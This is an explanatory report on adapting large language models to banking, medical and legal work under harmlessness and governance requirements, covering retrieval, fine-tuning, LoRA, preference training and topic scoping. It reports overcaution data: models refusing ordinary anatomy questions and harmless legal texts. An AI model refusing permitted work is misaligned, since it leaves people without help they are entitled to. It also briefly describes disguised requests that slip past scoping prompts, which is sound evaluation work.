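# Adapting large language models to a domain while meeting harmlessness and governance requirements

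## What is being adapted, and what harmlessness and governance require

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its makers build it for general use, so a hospital, law firm or bank usually has to change the model or the software around it to suit its own work. This is called domain adaptation. The resulting application has to be useful, avoid causing harm, and follow the rules that bind the organisation running it. The model comes with some safety training from its maker, but that training does not cover the organisation's own rules, and adaptation can weaken its effect.

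### A request to a bank's assistant

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated bank for testing banking assistants. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet opens the bank's app and asks the assistant to freeze the cards.

The application combines the customer's message with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the bank has written and the customer does not see. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) includes a sample prompt for an online shop that tells the agent to keep every message to three sentences, reveal no costs or margins, and create no discounts. Next, the application searches the bank's own documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The simulated bank has 698 such documents, covering products, procedures and internal rules. The model processes all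 of this as a single text and writes a continuation, which may be an answer to the customer or a command that makes one of the bank's software tools change something in an account.

In the lost-wallet case, the customer has asked for a freeze, but the rules for those cards and the record of transactions require the assistant to cancel them instead. A general model could not have learned this from the public internet. Even when Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents directly in the input, the best model they tested in early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models) completed 39.7% of the tasks on a single try. Mistakes here can cost money. *FraudBench* (2026), which reuses the same simulated bank, gives the assistant 17 tools. Some only read records, while others change a PIN or transfer funds. The main protection against a thief is an identity check on two of four personal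 details.

The Brazilian bank Itaú is building such a system. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) describes ia.i, an assistant that the bank runs on OpenAI's models within its own governance platform. The first phase reached about 300,000 customers. OpenAI is the provider, the firm that trains the general model. Itaú is both the adapter, which specialises the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users. One firm can also take over another's role. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Itaú anuncia compra da NeoSpace, startup de inteligência artificial* (2026), the bank agreed in October 2026 to buy an AI company that had worked for it for almost two years on credit, customer relations and fraud prevention. The purchase still needed regulators' approval.

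The division of roles matters because each firm knows things that the others do not. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) compares a deployer to a used-car buyer, who cannot determine the quality of what the seller is offering. The deployer cannot see what a model has learned. It can only test the model and read what the provider publishes about it. The provider has never seen the bank's rule book. Providers train against common concerns such as hate and profanity, but *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) argues that no list of common concerns can cover what each industry, jurisdiction and company needs.

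### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The Allen Institute for AI has documented the whole process for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text and then by a stage on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. Developers adapting a model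 to a domain therefore nearly always start from a finished one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write another one. The developer turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 Instruct went through all three in that order. People who adapt a model to a domain use the same methods on smaller budgets, often through low-rank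 adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through the same methods, with different examples. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained on 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 ordinary ones, which were included to keep the model useful. In preference tuning, the refusal is used as the preferred answer. The wording of refusals also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model itself generated under a system prompt. The human-written refusals had low probability under the starting model, and training on them raised the refusal rate and erased earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without that damage. Refusal is thus a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's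 other abilities.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers at each stage of its training. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised instruction tuning cut this to 3.0%, but the rate rose to 3.9% in the finished Instruct model. On a second collection, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8% respectively. The provider's own later training had therefore reversed part of the safety gain before anyone else adapted the model. Olmo 3 is a small open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. Most published experiments on adaptation use models of this kind, and their results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

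### Harmlessness depends on where the model works

Kaltenpoth and Müller adopt the 2021 definition by Askell and colleagues, under which a harmless model is not offensive, discriminatory or biased and refuses dangerous behaviour. This is a reasonable default for a provider, but it soon fails in a particular domain. As Achintalwar and colleagues point out, the developers of a medical application may not want the names of body parts treated as profanity, and a system that processes customer complaints must keep working when the complaints are abusive. A grocer's chatbot may need an extra ban on mentioning poisonous foods. It is more useful to define harmlessness as not producing or enabling harm, as judged by a stated standard in a stated context.

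Context includes how bad a given mistake would be. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. Context also includes who is asking and why. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) treats the label "harmful" as depending on the text of a request, the intent behind it and the context of use, including the person's role and authorisation. A request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation and a request to adapt it for an attack can use much the same vocabulary but require opposite decisions. At the bank, "How do thieves get past the identity check?" might come from a customer who has just had a suspicious phone call, or from a thief. The model has only the text and perhaps a claim about intent or context that it cannot verify.

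A standard has to give guidance on the uncertainty that will remain. Anthropic instructs its Claude models to consider how probable harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the only person at risk has consented. These instructions, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, also treat unhelpfulness as a drawback. A bank and a poison-control line could apply these considerations to the same question and properly reach different answers.

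### Governance requirements

A governance requirement is a rule that an application must demonstrably meet. It may come from law, a professional code or company policy. The EU AI Act, for example, imposes duties of transparency, risk management and testing (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Harms*). Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality, which pushes legal professionals towards small models on their own machines (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*). This duty affects where the model runs, not how it words its answers. As an example of company policy, Achintalwar and colleagues counted 306 enforceable policies in IBM's 46-page conduct guidelines.

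Governance and harmlessness overlap, since many rules exist to prevent harm. Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, list safety standards, legal mandates and institutional intent as things governance has to enforce. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) offers one way to separate them: refusal steers a model away from outputs it should not produce, while compliance steers it towards outputs an organisation expects. On that account, a chatbot that answers the same question differently on different days has a compliance problem, even if every answer is harmless. The distinction is helpful but imperfect, because many company rules are prohibitions.

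Two cases from the bank show how harmlessness differs from governance. Suppose a customer asks where to find a higher interest rate, and the assistant correctly names a rival's savings account. The answer harms nobody and may help the customer, but it breaks a rule against mentioning competitors. Testing only for harmful content would miss this failure. Now suppose a caller posing as the police has persuaded a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. She logs in, passes the identity check and requests a transfer below her daily limit. The assistant follows every written procedure and sends her money to a criminal, a failure that testing only against the rule book would miss.

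### Where a guardrail can stand

Guardrails are controls that enforce harmlessness or governance requirements, and they can be grouped by where they act on a request. An upstream guardrail controls what reaches the model. For example, a bank might block certain messages, remove card numbers from the text, or restrict retrieval to the logged-in customer's records. Rules in the system prompt are also upstream guardrails, but they work only to the extent that the model's training makes it follow them. A model-level guardrail works through the weights or the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a request. Trained refusal is the main example. A downstream guardrail controls what leaves the model. Examples include a filter on answers, a check that identity verification took place before a transfer goes through, and an employee who approves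 large payments. A guard model, a separate model that classifies text against a safety policy, can be used upstream or downstream.

Other writers divide the field differently. *Safety Compliance* (2025) has only model-level and system-level strategies. Chen and colleagues use "downstream" for the applications that people build on a model and for their users. Elsewhere, "upstream" often means the training data or a firm earlier in the supply chain. Classifying guardrails by their position on the path of a request makes cleaning training data a model-level guardrail, because its effect is in the weights, even though it happens long before any customer writes in.

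### Counting the two kinds of error

A guardrail can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. *PolicyAlign* (2026) includes both errors in its formal definition of the task, which allows a small probability of answers that violate the policy and another small probability of answers that are unhelpful or needlessly restrictive. These errors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and over-refusal, which is when a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

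Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 200 harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. The assistant answers 12 of the harmful requests, so its attack success rate is 12/200, or 6%. It declines 45 of the ordinary ones, so its over-refusal rate is 45/500, or 9%. After fine-tuning on customer conversations, it answers 30 of the harmful requests (15%) and declines 10 of the ordinary ones (2%). Customers will find the new version more pleasant, but it is less safe. Both rates are needed to judge an assistant, because one that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless.

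Such rates also depend on who judges the responses and what they count as unsafe. Latif and colleagues used an automated judge and counted a response as unsafe when it gave substantive help with the harmful request. Their "unsafe rate" is close to attack success rate, but they would count a vague reply that neither refuses nor helps as safe, while a strict definition of attack success rate would count it as a successful attack.

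Over-refusal can be a serious obstacle in specialised work, even with a leading model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, since succeeded by version 5.2, declined 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4%) from a medical licensing exam. Most of these concerned basic science, including ordinary anatomy and physiology. The model scored 79.7% when refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered. On another exam, most of the refusals came back as empty text, which looks more like a block outside the model than a refusal by the model. The researchers could not determine the cause from outside, and a hospital using the model would be in the same position. Refusal rates can also differ between branches of medicine, so a low rate in one does not guarantee a low rate in another.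 A month later, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found that the same model refused 3 of 610 mental-health conversations.

Telling a model more about the context can make it refuse more harmless requests. Kucherenko and colleagues gave four small open-weight models harmless prompts on subjects that come up in criminal law, with and without a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. The statement increased refusals in three of the models, by factors of 2 to 20 overall, and barely changed them in Qwen 3. They then tested paragraphs from real Swiss judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme-court statement and 69.0% with it. Gemma 4, which had reacted to such statements on the first set of prompts, refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without the statement.

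A model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a mean over-refusal rate of 11.9% across 72 models. Within some model families, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an over-refusal rate of 33.5%. But there was no general trade-off across all 72 models, and the groups with the fewest violations mostly refused harmless instructions no more often than models with far more violations.

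## Putting domain knowledge and task behaviour into a model

A bank's assistant needs knowledge, such as the overdraft fee and the conditions for each card. It also needs task behaviour, which covers how long an answer should be, which details to ask for, and when to pass a customer to staff. The two need different methods because a fee has to be exact and may change next month, whereas a good way of handling a complaint changes slowly and is easier to show in examples than to state in a document.

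Developers can train domain knowledge and task behaviour into a model's weights through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training. They can also leave the weights alone and change the model's input through retrieval or the system prompt. Many applications combine several of these methods.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats the provider's first training stage on text from one field, such as clinical guidelines, court judgments or a bank's manuals. Nobody has to write questions or label anything. Training lowers the next-token loss:

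$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* in a text of *T* tokens, and *p*θ is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Suppose a manual lists the overdraft fee as 8 pounds, and the model assigns the token "8" a probability of 0.02. That token adds 3.9 to the loss, but only 0.5 if training raises its probability to 0.6.

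A model trained on raw documents from a field handles the field's vocabulary better and may know more of its facts. But the training rewards continuing a document, not answering questions about it. The model may correctly complete a sentence from a bank's manual and still fail when a customer asks what it costs to go overdrawn. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes the usual result of such training as shallow memorisation. *KItCAT* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way on four collections of text answered an average of 17.6% of questions about them correctly. It scored 13.6% on a collection about 24 invented companies, which could not have appeared in its earlier training data.

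Training on far more text brings better results, though unevenly. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through training on 7.3 million German medical documents, compared with the simulated bank's 698. Training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so they merged each trained model with its original by interpolating between the two sets of weights. They tested the merged models at 18 points along the way, using multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge and another model's preferences to judge the quality of free-text answers.

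The preference scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for the multiple-choice scores. Only six models gave usable curves on both measures, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). But ratings of separate qualities showed a similar pattern, with clarity and helpfulness levelling off early while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. A hospital that judged such a model by how its answers read might stop training too soon. Only two of the eight models ended training with a higher score than they started with on health conversations marked against doctors' criteria.

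### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples, each containing a request, any accompanying documents, and the answer a competent employee would give. The loss is the same as before, but developers usually compute it only over the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than customers' requests.

Fine-tuning works well for teaching task behaviour, such as asking for clarification when a question could mean several things. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) fine-tuned small Granite models to do this and compared them with larger models that were only prompted to do it. When both had retrieved documents to work from, the larger models tended to omit some valid options, while the tuned models offered the user more of them without losing precision. One tuned model kept its lead on questions about banking and telecommunications, neither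 of which was in its training data, so knowing when to ask seems to carry over to new subjects.

In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned compact models to answer questions from the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. They used only 150 to 200 examples, each with passages from the rulebooks. In 30% of the examples, they left out the passage with the answer to teach the models to say when the documents do not settle a question. They measured the results with an automated score from 0 to 1 that rewarded answers for covering the obligations in the passages and penalised contradictions. Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.668 to 0.725, and the two other models they managed to train also improved.

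They then gave the same tuned models questions on Australian case law, and two of the three did worse than their untuned versions. Those two had learned to give the short answers that suit a rulebook, which cover very little of a long judgment. The third model had improved mainly by contradicting its sources less often, which is useful with any document. A firm that works under several legal systems should therefore expect to prepare separate training examples for each.

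Fine-tuning on answers is a riskier way to teach facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model may learn the style and format of expert answers but still invent the content.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs much more memory than running the model. LoRA makes training affordable for smaller organisations, and it works with any of the training losses described here. To the frozen weight matrix *W*₀ it adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

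$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers to train, which is 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Developers often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which lowers the share further. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts the overall reduction at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss of quality.

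The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀, so the developer can add it to the original weights after training, and the finished model runs no slower. The developer can also store *A* and *B* as a separate file, called an adapter. The bank could then keep one copy of the model with an adapter for complaints and another for mortgages. The low rank makes the correction less flexible, because at rank 16 it can change each matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

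LoRA does not work equally well on every model. Deußer and colleagues tried it on five models and abandoned two. One produced inconsistent text after they merged the adapter into its weights, and the other's loss hardly changed during training.

### Preference training

Sometimes it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. A customer disputes a payment, and one draft reply guesses at the outcome while the other passes the case to a member of staff. Preference training learns from such pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so without a separate scoring model, by lowering this loss:

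$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The request is *x*, the preferred answer is *y*w and the rejected one is *y*l. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

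When training starts, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the number inside σ becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It would fall to the same 0.22 if the preferred answer dropped to half its old probability and the rejected one to an eighth. The model would then be less likely to give either answer, and perhaps more likely to give one that nobody had checked. Preference training suits tone, caution and the decision to hand over to a person, but it is a poor way to teach fees, because training on a pair of answers can make one figure more likely than another without making it likely.

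### Retrieval

To prepare for retrieval, the developer splits the documents into passages and runs each through an encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the application encodes it too, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the model's input. Many systems also rank passages by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25, because an encoder can miss an exact rule number or product name.

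How well this works depends heavily on the search. Deußer and colleagues searched 13,705 rulebook passages, many with similar wording but different scope. They began with LegalBERT, an encoder pretrained on legal text, which put the correct passage among its top ten results only 25.6% of the time. Training it to fill in the missing words of a claim using the passage that supports it raised the figure to 49.5%. Training it next to place each question closer to its own passage than to others raised it to 73.2%, and adding BM25 raised it to 77.4%. These gains are less impressive beside the results for BM25 alone, which reached 67.8%, and a ready-made general encoder, which reached 75.8%.

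Even the best version missed the correct passage more than one time in five. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* points out that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because a model will accurately quote the wrong passage if that is what it receives. *From Memorization to Absorption* also objects that facts kept outside the weights are harder for the model to combine with what it has already learned. This matters most for questions that draw on many documents, since the search has to find all of them.

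However, retrieval gives an organisation much more control over what the model uses. If the overdraft fee rises, the bank replaces a document and encodes the new version, and the next answer can use the new figure. A fee learned in training isn't stored in any one place in the weights, so the bank would have to train the model on the new fee, check that the old one no longer appeared, and repeat its other tests in case the training had changed something else. Citation is also easier with retrieval, because the application records the passages it supplies and can show them to the customer. The bank can withdraw a document by deleting it from the index. It can also restrict each search to records the customer is allowed to see, although an error in this restriction can expose someone else's data.

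Common quality scores can miss these advantages. Deußer and colleagues ran two of their models again without the retrieved passages. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.657, barely below its 0.668 with passages, even though its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. The score penalises contradictions, and vague answers contain very few. They concluded that the main benefit of retrieval in their system was that answers could be traced to a rule. Anyone choosing a system for compliance work should therefore check the citations directly.

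### The system prompt

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change an application, because the model doesn't need retraining. The prompt suits behaviour that a firm can put into words and may want to change the same day, such as tone, response length or when a person takes over. It can also hold a few facts, such as opening hours. A long set of rules takes up space in every request, which is one reason some developers train models on written policies instead.

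Developers often add worked examples to the prompt, but these can make a model's output worse. Deußer and colleagues gave five models three examples each. Qwen 2.5's score rose from 0.668 to 0.725, the same score it reached through fine-tuning, but three of the other four models did worse. The examples were short, and the weaker models copied their length, leaving out obligations they had previously included. A firm that switches models needs to retest its prompts.

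### Confining an application to its task

An assistant built on a general model will write poems and explain physics for the bank's customers unless developers restrict its topics, which they call scoping. Unlike a safety rule, which forbids specific things, scoping blocks everything outside a list of allowed topics. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues compare it to computer security, where a careful administrator blocks access by default and grants each user only what they need.

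An off-topic answer may be correct and still be unacceptable. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct reply could breach the regulations under which the software operates. A question to a banking assistant about how thieves defeat the bank's identity check is on topic, but answering it may be dangerous. And if a customer mentions thoughts of suicide, replying only that the assistant handles banking would respect the topic limit but fail the customer. An application therefore needs both topic limits and safety rules, with a defined order of precedence for when they conflict.

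Most developers use the system prompt to limit an assistant to its domain. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 assistants, stating what each was for, what it should refuse and how to decline, and tried them on 20 open-weight models. They used ordinary exam questions as off-topic requests, then had another model rewrite the same questions to look relevant to the assistant's work. On average, the models refused 88% of the plain requests and 29% of the disguised ones. Qwen 3, with 235 billion parameters, refused 99.3% of the plain requests and 28.7% of the disguised ones. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 76.4% of the disguised requests, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

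These were 2025 models, and newer ones may follow their prompts better. Even with the 2025 models, a prompt that referred Llama 3.3 70B back to its stated policy raised its result by 41%.

Training offers a firmer limit on which requests a model will answer. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired permitted requests with good answers and all other requests with "I cannot answer that." For DPO, they marked the same refusal as preferred for off-topic requests and rejected for permitted ones. They also tried circuit breakers, a training method that pushes the model's internal activations for unwanted requests away from their usual direction so that it can no longer answer them normally.

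Plain supervised fine-tuning worked best when the training data contained many different kinds of off-topic request, but circuit breakers generalised better when it contained few. In an experiment on classification and text generation, models with only a system prompt rejected 42% of requests unlike any in the training data, and circuit breakers raised this to 79%. Training with one method and then the other often kept the advantages of both.

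Another option is to leave the model's answers unchanged and add a gate that rejects off-topic requests. Delcourt and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two small Llama 3.2 models. The best could tell science and engineering questions from others more than 90% of the time, whereas instructions in the prompt had proved fragile. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate trained only on permitted requests. This suits a bank, which has plenty of banking questions but cannot collect everything else people might ask. However, such a gate may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. For example, it might treat a banking question written in an unfamiliar dialect as off topic.

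### Fine-tuning and retrieval compared

Direct comparisons of fine-tuning and retrieval give conflicting answers. The clearest industrial case comes from BMW, where Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, used GPT-4o to write questions about two sets of company documents, 2,168 sections of car manuals and 3,456 reports of quality problems. They tested two OpenAI models and two open-weight Llama models, each in four forms: unadapted, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both.

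Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. With retrieval, the open-weight models could match the more expensive ones. Fine-tuning did change how the models wrote. On the manuals, it shortened GPT-4o's average answer from 166 tokens to 26, close to the length of the reference answers. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o wrote the questions, judged the answers and was one of the models tested.

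Sturm and colleagues also estimated the cost of getting a correct answer, counting 10 cents for a person to check each reply and 1 dollar for a person to do the work when the system failed. Retrieval made each request more expensive because the model had to process more text, but it saved more in human labour than it cost. On the quality reports, the unadapted system without retrieval cost 1.43 dollars per solved question, compared with 1 dollar for a person working alone.

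Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, got a different ranking. To test models on facts they could not have seen, they built more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. Each question required the model to combine several facts, and guessing would score 25%. They then compared three older open-weight models.

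| Model | Unadapted | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Continued pretraining again achieved little, although the researchers used a light form of it, applying LoRA to only some of the matrices. The lead of supervised fine-tuning calls for more caution because its training questions came from the same passages as the test questions, although a different model wrote each set. The fine-tuned models had therefore practised on the tested material and in the test's format. A bank could reproduce this advantage only by writing questions and answers for every document and updating them whenever a document changed.

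*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares Gemma 3 with MedGemma, its medically trained version, both with 4 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam, with and without retrieved passages, under the same prompt and settings. The medical model scored 53.3% and the general one 46.4%. Retrieval raised the general model's score by 0.9 points and lowered the medical model's by 1.9, but neither change was statistically significant.

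Buskila suggests several reasons. The questions require reasoning about a patient more than looking up a fact. The passages were explanations from a different exam and may not have contained the information needed. And a small model may struggle to read three extra passages while working out a diagnosis. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models or better sources.

Retrieval can also make a model worse at a task it has already been fine-tuned for. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised accuracy at sorting disaster messages into humanitarian categories from about 42% to 80%. Retrieved examples helped the untuned model, but every version of retrieval made the tuned one worse, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

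Retrieval works best when the answer is in a document the model was not trained on, as with BMW's manuals. Training is better suited to repeated judgements, such as sorting messages, and to tasks with no good source to search. Much of a bank's work needs both, and Deußer and colleagues' fine-tuning shows how to combine them. The documents supply the facts, and training teaches the model to use the relevant passage, ignore the others and indicate when none of them helps.

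### Automated pipelines

Someone still has to choose among these methods and then set the rank, the learning rate and dozens of other values. *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that automates these choices. The user supplies a task description, a dataset and any limits on money or computing power. The system then works through a chart of decisions, first choosing between retrieval, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then deciding details such as whether to use LoRA. At each step, some AI agents propose an option, drawing on about 100,000 published descriptions of models and datasets, and other agents check it against the data and the user's limits.

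Once the agents agree on a plan, the system tunes the remaining settings. It runs a few trials on a sample of the data, usually 10%, and uses the results to predict which values to try next. This avoids training hundreds of models to find a good one.

Across ten tasks, AutoAdapt was on average 25% more accurate, in relative terms, than earlier automated systems, and it added about 15 minutes and 4 dollars. Much of that advantage seems to come from choosing the right method and model, because the gains shrank when the researchers fixed both and let the systems choose only the settings. On medical exam questions, AutoAdapt reached 61.3%, against 58.1% for a standard library's default settings, and on a set of mathematics problems an older system beat it. All the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters.

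For an organisation with governance requirements, the main concern is that AutoAdapt searches for the lowest error on the user's task. The results cover accuracy, time and cost, so a plan that raised accuracy while weakening the model's refusals would look like a success. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that automation could speed up deployment without enough human review, and they describe AutoAdapt as support for decisions that people should still check.

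### Do stronger general models make specialised training unnecessary?

In medicine, part of the case for specialised training has weakened. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, a general model, on an exam set of the same size and kind as Buskila's. It scored 79.7% even with its refusals counted as errors, compared with 53.3% for the small medical model. The gap reflects model size as much as training, but an organisation free to use either model would have little reason to choose the small one for its knowledge.

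Specialised training does not always improve performance, even when the models compared are the same size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned for medicine. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident. The study traces this to the fine-tuned model relying too heavily on certain internal components, and found no sign that fine-tuning had reorganised its knowledge.

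Other medical models do improve on the general models they were built from. *Medmarks* (2026) evaluated six recent ones and found gains on most of its datasets. However, newer general models can catch up. One of the medical models scored 0.552 on the benchmark's automatically checked questions, just behind Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, at 0.559. The medical model still led on open-ended questions, by 0.476 to 0.413.

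Supplying good documents can also close the gap. *MedMeta* (2026) tested MedGemma and its general counterpart, Gemma, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews. AI judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions when the models worked from memory. When both models received the source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. On this evidence, spending on better search may help more with such a task than spending on a medical model.

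Some adaptation is still needed. The bank has to supply its current fees, and the tests in the simulated bank showed that a model given the right documents can still fail to apply the procedures correctly.

Fine-tuning is still worthwhile for narrow, repeated tasks. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to write the questions that guide a system in extracting facts from text. Fine-tuning raised their average score from about 53 to 62.7, higher than the scores of the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 without tuning. The tuned models did best on the kinds of text for which they had 5,000 training examples and gained less where they had a few hundred or a couple of thousand. Newer general models may have narrowed this lead, but a small model that does one job well is also cheaper to run thousands of times a day.

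Confidentiality is a further reason to specialise. Deußer and colleagues note that many financial institutions cannot send their questions to an outside provider and have to run models on their own hardware, which in practice limits them to about 12 billion parameters. These firms cannot use the strongest general models, so a small model with good retrieval and some further training may be their best option. Doll and colleagues found that training their German medical models narrowed the gap to unadapted models of the next size up, and that the gap narrowed most for the largest models they adapted.

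## Turning written rules into model behaviour

Most organisations already have written rules, such as a bank's conduct code, product rules and complaints procedure. Training an assistant to continue the text of these documents does not show it how to follow them. The model learns that "Employees must not accept" often precedes "gifts", but the documents contain no example of a customer offering an adviser concert tickets, or of a good reply to the offer.

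Achintalwar and colleagues faced this problem with IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines. They concluded that tuning on the raw text would teach a model the guide's vocabulary and general patterns, but that the text contained too little information for the model to learn the policies themselves. They did not test this, though it fits the weak results of continued pretraining on small collections of documents. Applying written rules can also require facts that the rules don't state. For example, IBM forbids employees to work for a competitor, and a model cannot apply that rule without knowing which companies compete with IBM.

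### IBM's Alignment Studio

Alignment Studio, IBM's 2024 design, was an early attempt to turn written rules into model behaviour. It has three parts: Framers turn a policy document into training data, Instructors train the model, and Auditors test the result.

The conduct guide sets out its 306 policies in about 11,500 words. For the Framers stage, the researchers extracted its paragraphs with their topics, its questions and answers, and its highlighted examples. These extracts supported only two kinds of task, summarising and answering questions, which was too narrow for training. The researchers therefore prompted larger models, including Llama 2 70B, with a few of the extracts to generate more varied tasks, which produced about 100,000 synthetic examples. After removing malformed examples and setting a small share aside for testing, they had about 76,000 for training, or roughly 250 per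 policy.

That average does not guarantee that every policy is well covered. The design therefore includes an ontology, a structured map of the people, organisations and assets in the guide and how they are related. Public data from Wikidata extends the map. Developers can check that the training data includes every term in the map at least once. The map can also supply missing facts, such as what makes another company a competitor.

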